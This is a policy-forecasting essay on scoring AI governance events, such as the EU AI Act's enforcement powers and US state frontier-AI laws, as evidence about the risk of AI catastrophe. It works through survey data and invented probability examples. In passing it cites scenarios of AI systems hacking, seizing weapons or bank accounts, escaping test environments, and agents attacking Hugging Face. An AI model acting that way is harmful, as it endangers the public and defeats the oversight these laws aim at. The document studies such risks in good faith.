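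Most of that could easily come from the million deaths. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1% and would go to 10% on learning of such a disaster, before knowing how governments would respond. She thinks a weak response is 75% likely, and she would go to 12% if the response is weak and 4% if it is strong. Her relative risk for the disaster and the weak response together is 12, but the weak response only raises her forecast from 10% to 12%, a factor of 1.2. A rubric that listed 12 under "government fails to act" would overstate the effect of the weak response tenfold. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask for the forecast after the disaster alone, so nobody can separate the two effects using their figures.

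The question about high investment has the same problem. It covers the three years after the world's total spending on computing for machine learning reaches $1 trillion. During that time, most of a panel of experts must strongly agree that AI is hard to align and that most systems built in an economically useful way would be dangerous. In each year, mentions of AI safety in Congress must also stay below roughly the number Covid received in 2021. Only this last condition concerns governance, and it is an odd one, because Congress could pass a strong frontier AI law with a moderate amount of talk and still satisfy it. An expert whose forecast quadruples is probably reacting to the news that useful systems are dangerous.

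The two groups' answers differ more as likelihood ratios than as relative risks (4.2 and 1.3). An expert who starts at 16.8% and multiplies by 4.2 reaches 71%, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 12. A superforecaster who starts at 0.25% and multiplies by 1.3 reaches 0.33%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Relative risks also don't carry over between people with different priors. Someone at 30% who applied the experts' 4.2 would end up at 126%. This is a good reason for a rubric to record likelihood ratios even where its source gives relative risks.

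The shutdown question shows that forecasts of risk can rise even when a regulator takes strong action. It resolves "yes" if developers try to disable one of their own AI systems after it does something like hacking, seizing weapons or taking over a bank account, whether they act freely or because a regulator makes them. Both groups said that a "yes" would raise their forecasts. Ordering such a shutdown is about the strongest power a regulator can have, but the forecasters would still be more worried afterwards because of what they had learned about the AI. They might be less worried than if the regulator had done nothing, but the survey didn't cover that comparison.

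The rated questions include almost no good news about governance, largely because the interviewers normally asked people to trace a path of increasingly strong signs that risk was rising. A few hopeful ideas still made the long list. One was an international body, with the United States and China as members, that checks whether countries follow standards for AI development. The expert who suggested it imagined it coming after a major AI disaster. Another expert proposed a failure to build adequate regulation as a warning sign, but the researchers never turned that into a finished question. Neither idea reached the main survey, so there is no figure for the event forecasters most often have to score, the passage of a routine safety law in an ordinary year.

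### Forecasts of what a policy would do

A 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, came closer to asking about policies directly. Aldred (2023) reports in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* that about 20 people took part over two days, in teams that mixed technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters. They worked from four imagined versions of 2030, identified developments that would push the world toward each, and then made forecasts with and without various policies. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are medians.

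The best-known result concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable and then use the new capability to do it again. Participants considered a form in which a language model working as an agent improves the software wrapped around it. They gave this a 90% chance if the law let models call their own interfaces, which is how such an agent sends itself new requests, and a 67% chance if the law limited those calls. They also considered adding export controls that would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release the code of a sufficiently powerful language model. They put the chance at 60% with both policies and 90% with one or neither.

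The workshop's own numbers don't support putting the 23-point drop in a rubric under "interface limits". Participants gave the limits a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027, and gave both the limits and the export controls a 5% chance, so most of the worlds with limits also have export controls. If the chance of self-improvement is 67% across all the worlds with limits and 60% in those with both policies, it has to be about 85% in the rest. On those figures, interface limits alone would lower the chance from 90% to 85%, and most of the 23-point drop depends on having both policies. This may be reading too much into medians from a handful of people, who may not have been the same people for each question.

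These figures also leave out the step from self-improvement to catastrophe. A forecaster who puts catastrophe at 10% if this kind of self-improvement happens, and at 2% if it doesn't, would lower their overall estimate of catastrophe from 9.2% to 7.4% on the full drop from 90% to 67%. The workshop's participants gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, but Aldred gives no corresponding figure for a world with the policy in place.

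Participants thought that legal limits on computing capacity would raise the chance of more than ten companies or other actors being at the frontier in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the leaders could no longer pull away by using more computing power. More competitors could make the race more dangerous, but the group that discussed this thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh that risk. A rubric that gives every restriction a ratio below 1 implicitly relies on the same judgement.

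### Why a strong policy can look useless

Aldred concludes from the interface forecasts that if this kind of self-improvement is a serious worry, making the limits more likely could do a lot of good. This reasoning treats a conditional forecast as an estimate of cause and effect. The 67% is a forecast for worlds in which the limits become law, and those worlds may be unusual in other ways. Developers in them may be more cautious, or something may have gone badly wrong and frightened Congress.

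Another of the workshop's results shows how much this can matter. Participants put the chance of limits on computing capacity by 2025 at 10%, rising to 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, meaning one bad enough for a senior figure in a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. If we treat 10% as the chance without such a catastrophe and 30% as the chance with one, we can add some invented figures to make an example. In this example, the chance of such a catastrophe is 20%, the risk of extinction is 20% if one has happened and 5% if not, and limits on computing capacity would cut either risk by 35%.

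A forecaster who learns only that the limits have passed should think it 43% likely that there has been a disaster, which puts her forecast of extinction at 7.4%. If she learns only that the limits have failed to pass, a disaster is just 16% likely, but her forecast is also 7.4%. The relative risk is therefore 1 and the value of information is zero, even though the policy removes more than a third of the danger. In practice she would also know about any disaster, and her forecast would then reflect the full benefit of the limits.

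But someone answering a question about 2050 can't yet know whether the disaster will happen, so she has to average over worlds with it and worlds without it. This could be part of why the superforecasters found limits on computing capacity so uninformative, though they may simply have thought the limits wouldn't matter. A ratio collected years ahead is therefore the wrong one for a rubric to apply when the governance event happens, unless the forecaster first sets aside whatever she has learned in the meantime.

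### How far to trust the numbers

The averages in the conditional trees study often depend heavily on one forecaster. The clearest case is a question on whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of services and institutions such as their bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030. The superforecasters' average relative risk was 13.4. One of the eight thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised their forecast of AI risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a hundredfold rise. The other seven had an average relative risk of about 1, and three of them wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all.

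The average multiplier of 23.2 for the disaster with an ineffectual response also owes its size to a single strong opinion, as the published averages show. A forecaster who gives an event a 6% chance, the group's average for this one, can't consistently let it multiply their forecast of extinction by more than about 17. With a larger multiplier, the chance of the event and extinction together would exceed the chance of extinction. The average could reach 23.2 only because someone thought the event much less likely than 6% and gave it a very large multiplier.

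McCaslin and colleagues defend plain averages by arguing that one outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason to use them for finding questions worth asking, but a poor basis for a standard multiplier, because a forecaster who adopts 23.2 is mostly adopting the view of one anonymous person out of the seven who answered.

People also changed their answers between surveys. For the questions about events by 2030, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick ratings and their main ratings two months later was only 0.03. Everyone who gave a quick rating had said that fast growth in revenue from deep learning would give them no information about extinction, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Some change is to be expected, since people had 20 minutes instead of one and the wording of a few questions had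 changed. The ratings for 2050 to 2070 look far steadier, with an overall correlation of 0.99, but this is probably largely because of the person who rated the million-death disaster very highly both times. For most of the other later questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

Many superforecasters also began with answers that broke the rules of probability, and the survey software had to prompt them to revise. The funders and their networks had recommended the experts, who were already worried about AI. With four to six experts and at most eight superforecasters on each question, no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The researchers advise against putting much weight on the ratings.

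### What forecasters did when governance changed

A follow-up survey in early 2024, about seven months after the main one, gives a little evidence of how forecasts actually changed as governance did. Seven of the superforecasters answered it. Between the two surveys, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute. Most rubrics would score all of these as good news. Five of the seven hadn't changed their forecasts of extinction, and the other two had raised theirs, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%.

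The researchers suggest that the rises could be due to events in those months or to the exercise itself, which made people think through 16 combinations of bad news. The two forecasts might have risen further without the governance events. But nobody's forecast in this very small group went down over what was probably the busiest period for AI governance up to then.

Toby Ord's February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, covered the same months and reached a similar conclusion. Ord is an Oxford researcher whose book *The Precipice* had put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. In the talk he called the shift in what governments were willing to discuss "amazing" and said better governance lowered the risk. He thought the race between the largest technology companies raised it, and that the move to language models raised it in some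 ways and lowered it in others. His overall verdict on AI was "mixed", and he gave no new estimate.

His reason was that his original figures were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had moved that far. A 1 in 10 rounded this way could stand for anything from about 3% to 30%, so a fairly large fall could leave it unchanged. His verdict is also a net one, so it doesn't show how much he thought governance had lowered the risk before he accounted for the race.

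Ord's account of Covid is relevant to the question of an ineffectual response. Many people in biosecurity had expected the usual cycle of panic, spending and then neglect. Instead governments never panicked, and spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. The workshop's participants, by contrast, repeatedly said that a warning shot would galvanise governments. If Covid is the better guide, a forecaster should expect a weak response to an AI disaster, and her forecast should already account for most of its effect before it happens. A strong response would be more surprising and ought to change her forecast more.

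In an interview with 80,000 Hours the following year, Ord was still unsure whether the risk from AI had gone up or down since his book. He thought the biggest effects on safety had come from luck in how the technology developed, such as language models learning about human values from human writing, rather than from deliberate attempts to steer it. If he is right, a forecaster could score every law and promise correctly and still miss most of the evidence that should have changed her forecast.

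## When does a binding law count as a stronger constraint, and how much?

The surveys of forecasters give no figure for the passage of an ordinary AI safety law, so anyone scoring such a law has to work out the size of the update by estimating how much the law would reduce the risk if developers had to obey it, and how likely it is to become binding on them.

### From bill to enforcement

A law can go through six stages. Someone proposes it, the legislature passes it, and in the United States a governor or the president signs it. It then comes into force, which gives it legal effect, but its main duties may not apply until later. Finally, a public authority enforces it by using its powers against someone who has broken the rules.

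A law can take effect in stages that are years apart. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A journalist could accurately report on any of these three dates that the AI Act had taken effect, and a forecaster who made the full update each time would count the same law three times.

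She can avoid this by counting at each stage only the part of the update she hasn't already made. In an invented example, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% if a regulator enforces a bill and 10% otherwise. She gives the bill a 40% chance of passing. Assuming each earlier step happens, she puts the chance at 80% that it is signed, 95% that the law survives until it comes into force, 90% that its main duties then become applicable, and 60% that the regulator enforces them. For simplicity, she ignores anything she could learn from the law and assumes it doesn't reduce the risk unless it is enforced.

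| Stage reached | Chance of eventual enforcement | Forecast | Move on reaching this stage | Move if the law gets no further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 16% | 9.67% | – | +0.33 points |
| Passed | 41% | 9.18% | −0.49 points | +0.82 points |
| Signed | 51% | 8.97% | −0.21 points | +1.03 points |
| In force | 54% | 8.92% | −0.05 points | +1.08 points |
| Applicable | 60% | 8.80% | −0.12 points | +1.20 points |
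| Enforced | 100% | 8.00% | −0.80 points | – |

A forecaster who started at 10%, subtracted two percentage points when the bill passed and subtracted two more when the governor signed it would already be at 6%, even though the law could never justify a forecast below 8%.

Nearly half of the total fall comes from enforcement, because this forecaster doubts the regulator. If she trusted it more, she would make more of the update when the bill passed. In practice, developers also tend to change what they do before anyone fines them, which is another reason to move some of the 0.80 points to earlier stages. The score for "safety law blocked" has to depend on when the law is blocked. As the last column shows, her risk estimate rises by a third of a point if the bill dies in committee, but by over a point if the law is overturned after the governor has signed it.

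The signing of the Illinois audit law provided almost no new information, especially because the governor had already promised to sign it, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). It is still uncertain whether the law's main duties will survive until they take effect. Large developers must register with the state from January 2027, but they don't need a safety framework or an audit until January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

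The signing of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gave forecasters new information, some of it unfavorable. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* noted at the time that the text she first signed allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but her press release gave figures of $1 million and $3 million. The final law uses the lower figures. A forecaster who had given the bill full credit in June should have reduced that credit in December, even though the governor had just signed it.

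New York has since made enforcement look more likely. It opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Forecasters should hardly change their estimates just because the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as scheduled.

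### What sets the size

The two-point gap between a failed bill and an enforced law is an invented figure. For a real law, the gap depends mostly on whom the law covers, what it requires them to do, what happens to them if they disobey, and how easy it is to repeal.

The American frontier laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the state, wherever the company is based, so they cover nearly all the companies that people forecasting catastrophe worry about. But the heaviest duties don't apply to a well-funded newcomer with little revenue, which could train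 an extremely capable model and have to give the state only a basic transparency report and reports of serious incidents.

These companies' duties vary more. The weakest is disclosure, which requires a developer to describe its own precautions. An audit is stronger because somebody else checks the description. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Illinois law as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. Letting a regulator stop a release would be stronger still, but none of the state laws does so.

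The Illinois audit has useful safeguards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state can also penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, which makes enforceable a promise the company could once have ignored. But the company still writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. If a developer follows a weak framework, the auditor should still report that it complied.

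California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, tells a state agency to set up a scheme for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The law is therefore weaker than it sounds in Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which presents it as California taking the lead on assessing those risks. The summary that GovBuddy, a legislation tracker, placed above the text is also wrong. It describes a new state commission to oversee AI, which the final law doesn't create, so a forecaster who relied on it would score a provision that doesn't exist. SB 813 may still help indirectly, because Illinois will need competent auditors when its audits begin on January 1, 2028, which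 is also SB 813's deadline for the approval criteria.

Penalties look very different once they are set against revenue. A developer with $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, so the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois or New York is worth less than half an hour of sales. The maximum for a repeat violation is worth about 80 minutes. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million, and it comes to eleven days of revenue however large the company grows. A fixed fine gets weaker every year that the company expands. (Fines aren't the only cost of being caught, since customers and insurers also read the news, but that is harder to put a number on.)

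Enforcement of the state laws also depends heavily on one elected official. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties in Illinois, and members of the public can't sue under either the Illinois or the New York law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Strongest requirement | Power to stop a release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Providers of models with systemic risk | Testing and risk reduction, open to evaluation by the Commission | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
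| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | No developer | None, since assessment is optional | No | None |

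The last feature is how easily somebody can undo the law. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature. A state legislature can repeal a state law, a court can strike it down, and Congress can preempt it. The European Parliament and the member states must both approve changes to the AI Act, but they still agreed to amend it within about eight months of a Commission proposal.

### The EU: two events, two scores

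That amendment, known as the Omnibus, became law in July 2026, a few days before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers. The two changes need separate scores in a forecast of catastrophe, because someone keeping a single score for the EU might have treated them as cancelling out and recorded no change.

The Commission's new powers matter directly because they let it evaluate a model, restrict access to it or fine its provider, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause large-scale harm, must try to make them misbehave in tests, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. Arab48 points out that models already on sale before the duties began have a transition period, so a model's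 release date affects which duties apply to it.

The update on 2 August was still small, because the date had been in the Act since 2024. Suppose a forecaster's risk estimate is 10% without the Commission's powers and 9% with them. In June she thought the powers were 90% likely to arrive on time, and her main doubt was whether the Omnibus would delay them too. Her forecast was then 9.1%, and their arrival lowered it by 0.1 percentage points. She will learn more from how the Commission uses the powers, starting with the information requests it sent to developers in August.

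The powers are weakest before release. Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before they go on sale, but Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave a narrower account in October. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules while a company is still testing a model, unless the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. AI agents had done this earlier in the year when they attacked the software platform Hugging Face. This is a serious limit for forecasts of loss of control, because a dangerous model may do its damage inside the company that built it, and on this reading the Act applies only after something has gone wrong. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to models in testing at all, so the courts may narrow it further. The New York and Illinois laws are stronger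 here, because they require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

In October the Commission was also drafting rules for imposing fines. It normally has five years to fine a company, but under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A company would find it harder to escape a fine by dragging out an investigation. That makes enforcement slightly more likely, though the rules are only a draft.

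The Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028. These systems are used for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing, or built into products like medical devices. The delay should raise a forecast of how many people AI will unfairly refuse a job. It hardly affects how developers train or contain their most capable models, so its likelihood ratio for loss of control is close to 1. The ratio could be slightly above 1, because some high-risk systems run power and water supplies and because the delay shows that European governments will loosen AI rules under pressure. They might also loosen the rules for general-purpose models.

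The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These fines are more than twice the maximum for a developer that fails to control a dangerous model. A rubric that ranked laws by penalty would put this ban first, even though its likelihood ratio is 1 in a forecast of loss of control.

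### When a constraint weakens

The same questions apply to a veto, a repeal or a federal attempt to override the states. The forecaster has to ask what the constraint would have done, how much she was already counting on it, and what is likely to replace it.

The chance of a replacement law matters most for SB 1047, the California bill on safety testing and "kill switches" that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which drew on the work of an expert group he had convened. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, SB 53 is narrower than some earlier proposals, which would have required a kill switch and outside audits. The veto therefore left a frontier law possible in California, but meant that it would probably come later and be weaker.

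Suppose a forecaster's risk estimate was 9% with SB 1047, 10% with no law and 9.7% with a weaker successor. If she thought a successor was 60% likely after the veto, she should have moved to 9.82% that day, and then to 9.7% when the successor became law. Someone who moved to 10% after the veto would also have ended at 9.7%, but would have been too pessimistic for a year.

Expectations matter more for the revocation of Executive Order 14110. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and it required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. He had campaigned on revoking it, so most of the news came with the November 2024 election. A forecaster who put the chance of revocation at 50% before the vote and 95% after it should have made nine-tenths of her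 update in November and the rest in January.

The order's reporting duty had some value because a government can't respond to a dangerous training run that it doesn't know about. But it gave nobody the power to stop one, and any later president could remove it, so its adoption and revocation deserved equally modest scores. The three state frontier laws have since restored some of what it provided. They start at the same 10^26 threshold, but their incident reports go to state agencies, which lack the federal government's intelligence services.

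Federal pre-emption, where national law overrides state law, is harder to score because many attempts have failed or stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. None of these actions is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has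 the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The states' later actions are some evidence of how much the order mattered. New York finished its law three months after the order, and Illinois passed the country's first audit requirement two months later. But in May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled. Colorado's original Act covered decisions on jobs, housing and credit, so its replacement matters to a forecast of catastrophe mainly as a sign that lawsuits can pressure a legislature into weakening a law.

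A federal bill could override state laws and still reduce the risk, so a rubric should not automatically score pre-emption as bad news. In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It also required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Developers would have faced audits twice as often as under Illinois law, and throughout the country, but no state could have responded to a new danger for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year provision on those grounds, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" in a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead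 on AI Regulation*.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate in November. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would make the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, a floor that overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones alone. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, the full text isn't public, and Trump could veto the result. Even so, these events can lower a risk estimate before any law changes. Suppose a forecaster thought in October that there was a 30% chance Congress would wipe out the state laws, which she thinks reduce risk by half a point. If the election and the outline cut that chance to 10%, her risk estimate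 should fall by a tenth of a point.

### Could a safety law raise the risk?

All of this assumes that a safety law either makes catastrophe less likely or has no effect. Critics dispute that for three main reasons. A strict law could push development to places with fewer rules. It could concentrate power in the few companies that can afford to comply. And it could lead governments and the public to relax when a dangerous system is certified as safe.

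The argument that developers can escape regulation by relocating is fairly weak against the current state laws. These laws apply wherever a developer offers its models, so moving the head office would not avoid them. To escape them, a company would have to give up its customers in New York, California and Illinois. In the debate Keith reports, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult, but he was talking about smaller businesses and a wide range of online rules. Frontier developers are more likely to escape by building a model and using it internally in another state. The New York law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model built and used entirely elsewhere.

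Schruers also argued that conflicting rules cost smaller businesses most, which is the usual reason for expecting regulation to concentrate an industry. The frontier laws partly avoid this by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from the heaviest duties. Schruers's group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't measure how the laws affect the chance of a disaster.

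False assurance is a more serious worry. An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by models that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A developer with a certificate from a lenient body would have had less reason to be careful than with no law at all. The final version has no such immunity and only lets a court consider an audit as evidence. A forecaster could reasonably have scored the early bill above 1 and the final law just below it, though they share a bill number and have nearly the same purpose.

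Supporters answer that without a law nobody outside the company can check anything. They also argue that a legal minimum protects careful developers from being undercut. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, made a similar argument in October, saying there was a clear danger that some companies under competitive pressure would release products without enough testing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If every developer has to test, the one that tests properly loses less ground. But a legal minimum only has this effect if it is high enough to change what the least careful company does, and a company that writes its own framework can set its minimum low.

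A forecaster who is unsure whether a law will help or hurt can weight each possible effect by its probability. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% without the law. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the Illinois audits will help and lower the risk to 9%, a 20% chance that they will do nothing, and a 10% chance that false assurance will raise it to 11%. Her forecast with the law is then 9.4%. At those odds, the law would raise her forecast only if false assurance took the risk above 17%. The disagreement is therefore about how likely and how large each effect is, and evidence can bear on both.

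Forecasters can check for relocation by tracking where developers carry out their largest training runs and whether they keep new models out of Europe, or out of New York and Illinois after January. They can check for concentration by tracking whether companies below the revenue threshold still start building frontier models, or instead stop short of the frontier or sell themselves to larger rivals.

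The first Illinois audit reports, due from 2028, will be the best test of whether the audits give false assurance. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that every first-round report will be clean if the audits are rigorous, and an 80% chance if they do nothing or give false assurance. A complete set of clean reports should then raise her forecast from 9.4% to 9.8%, while a few reports of serious failings should lower it to 9.1%, because audits that find problems are more likely to be rigorous. This calculation leaves out what the failings would show about the developers, which could outweigh the effect.

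Comparing each company's audits with what later goes wrong there would help, but Illinois's yearly public reports on safety incidents, which start in 2029, will be anonymous and aggregated. Outsiders will have to rely on incidents that become public in other ways. Supporters would have a stronger case if a developer delayed or changed a release because of an audit, but outsiders will learn of this only if the company or an employee reveals it.

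### Scoring the laws

No published source gives likelihood ratios for these laws, so the ones below are a proposal for forecasts of loss of control or a similar catastrophe. Each ratio covers the whole event and assumes that it came as a complete surprise and that the authorities then enforced whatever it required. A forecaster who followed the news has already made part of that update, and the last column shows what was still uncertain in early December 2026. With a prior of 10%, a ratio of 0.90 lowers the probability to about 9.1%, and a ratio of 0.97 lowers it to about 9.7%.

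The EU's powers get the largest score because only they combine a way to stop a release with fines that a large company would notice. They would score higher if they clearly covered models in testing. Illinois scores higher than California or New York because of its audits. The three state laws cover mostly the same companies and require many of the same documents, so multiplying their ratios would exaggerate their combined effect.

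| Law or event | Main reason for the score | Proposed ratio | Still uncertain in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Can stop a release and fine 3% of turnover, but weak during testing | 0.90 | Whether the Commission uses them, and whether courts agree with its reading |
| EU delay to high-risk duties | Concerns other kinds of AI system | 1.00 | Whether looser rules for general-purpose models follow |
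| EU ban on non-consensual sexual images | Unrelated to loss of control | 1.00 | Nothing relevant |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, with small fines | 0.97 | How firmly the state enforces it |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and faster incident reports, with small fines | 0.96 | How firmly the state enforces it after January |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits, with small fines | 0.94 | Whether the audits survive until 2028 and find anything |
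| California SB 813 | Optional for developers | 0.99 | Whether good auditors apply and developers hire them |
| Veto of SB 1047 | Lost testing and shutdown duties, with a weaker successor likely | 1.04 | Nothing |
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Lost federal reporting, which was easy to remove | 1.02 | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365 | Threatens state laws but overrides none | 1.01 | Whether any court strikes down a frontier law |
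| FRONTIER Act as a federal floor, if enacted | National audits and reporting, with stronger state laws left in place | 0.93 | Nearly everything, including the text |

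## What do regulator actions add to the evidence?

The ratios proposed above for AI laws assume that authorities enforce those laws, which a statute can't guarantee. An authority needs enough staff to read what developers send it, technical access to the models, and political backing for acting against some of the world's richest companies. Forecasters learn whether an authority has all three mainly by watching what it does.

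The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for supervising general-purpose models in the EU. It had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considered the office significantly under-resourced and cited a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

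Before the Commission gained the power to demand access to models in August, it depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting about the cyber risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

There is also some evidence of political backing. In July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). It did so even though President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

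### What each act costs

An authority that doesn't intend to enforce a law can still issue a warning, but it is unlikely to spend years defending a fine in court. The more time and money an authority puts into an action, the stronger the evidence that it intends to enforce the law. The cost to the company also matters because it gives the company a reason to change.

The ranking and figures below are a proposal. Suppose a forecaster thinks a regulator is equally likely to be passive or firm, where a firm regulator will make developers fix serious failures. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 9% with a firm regulator and 10% with a passive one, so her starting estimate is 9.5%. The fourth column shows how many times more likely a firm regulator is than a passive one to go as far as the act in that row.

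| Furthest act so far | Cost to the authority | Cost to the company | Times likelier if firm | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Almost nothing | Bad publicity | 1.05 | 9.49% |
| Binding information request | Some staff time | Staff time, and a possible fine for a false answer | 1.2 | 9.45% |
| Formal investigation | Months of work, and embarrassment if it finds nothing | Legal costs and nervous investors | 2.5 | 9.29% |
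| Order to change practices | Proving a failure and choosing a remedy | Changing how it builds or tests models | 5 | 9.17% |
| Fine | Defending the decision in court | Money | 8 | 9.11% |
| Market restriction or recall | Angry customers and possible retaliation by other governments | Lost sales | 15 | 9.06% |
| Penalty upheld in court | Years of litigation | No further way to escape the penalty | 20 | 9.05% |

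The forecaster should use only the row for the furthest step the regulator has taken. Regulators usually send a request before they do anything else, so multiplying the figures for a request, an investigation and a fine would count the request three times.

The table covers only what an action reveals about the regulator, not how it affects safety. An order could do more for safety than a fine, because a company can pay a fine and carry on as before. The AI Act allows settlements in which a developer offers to fix a problem and the Commission makes the offer legally binding. These could also do more for safety than a fine, so a rubric should score them as orders, even though the cases end without a penalty.

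Threats belong in the top row, whatever action they threaten. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall would be very strong evidence of a firm regulator, but mentioning one at a press briefing takes almost no effort.

### The Commission's information requests

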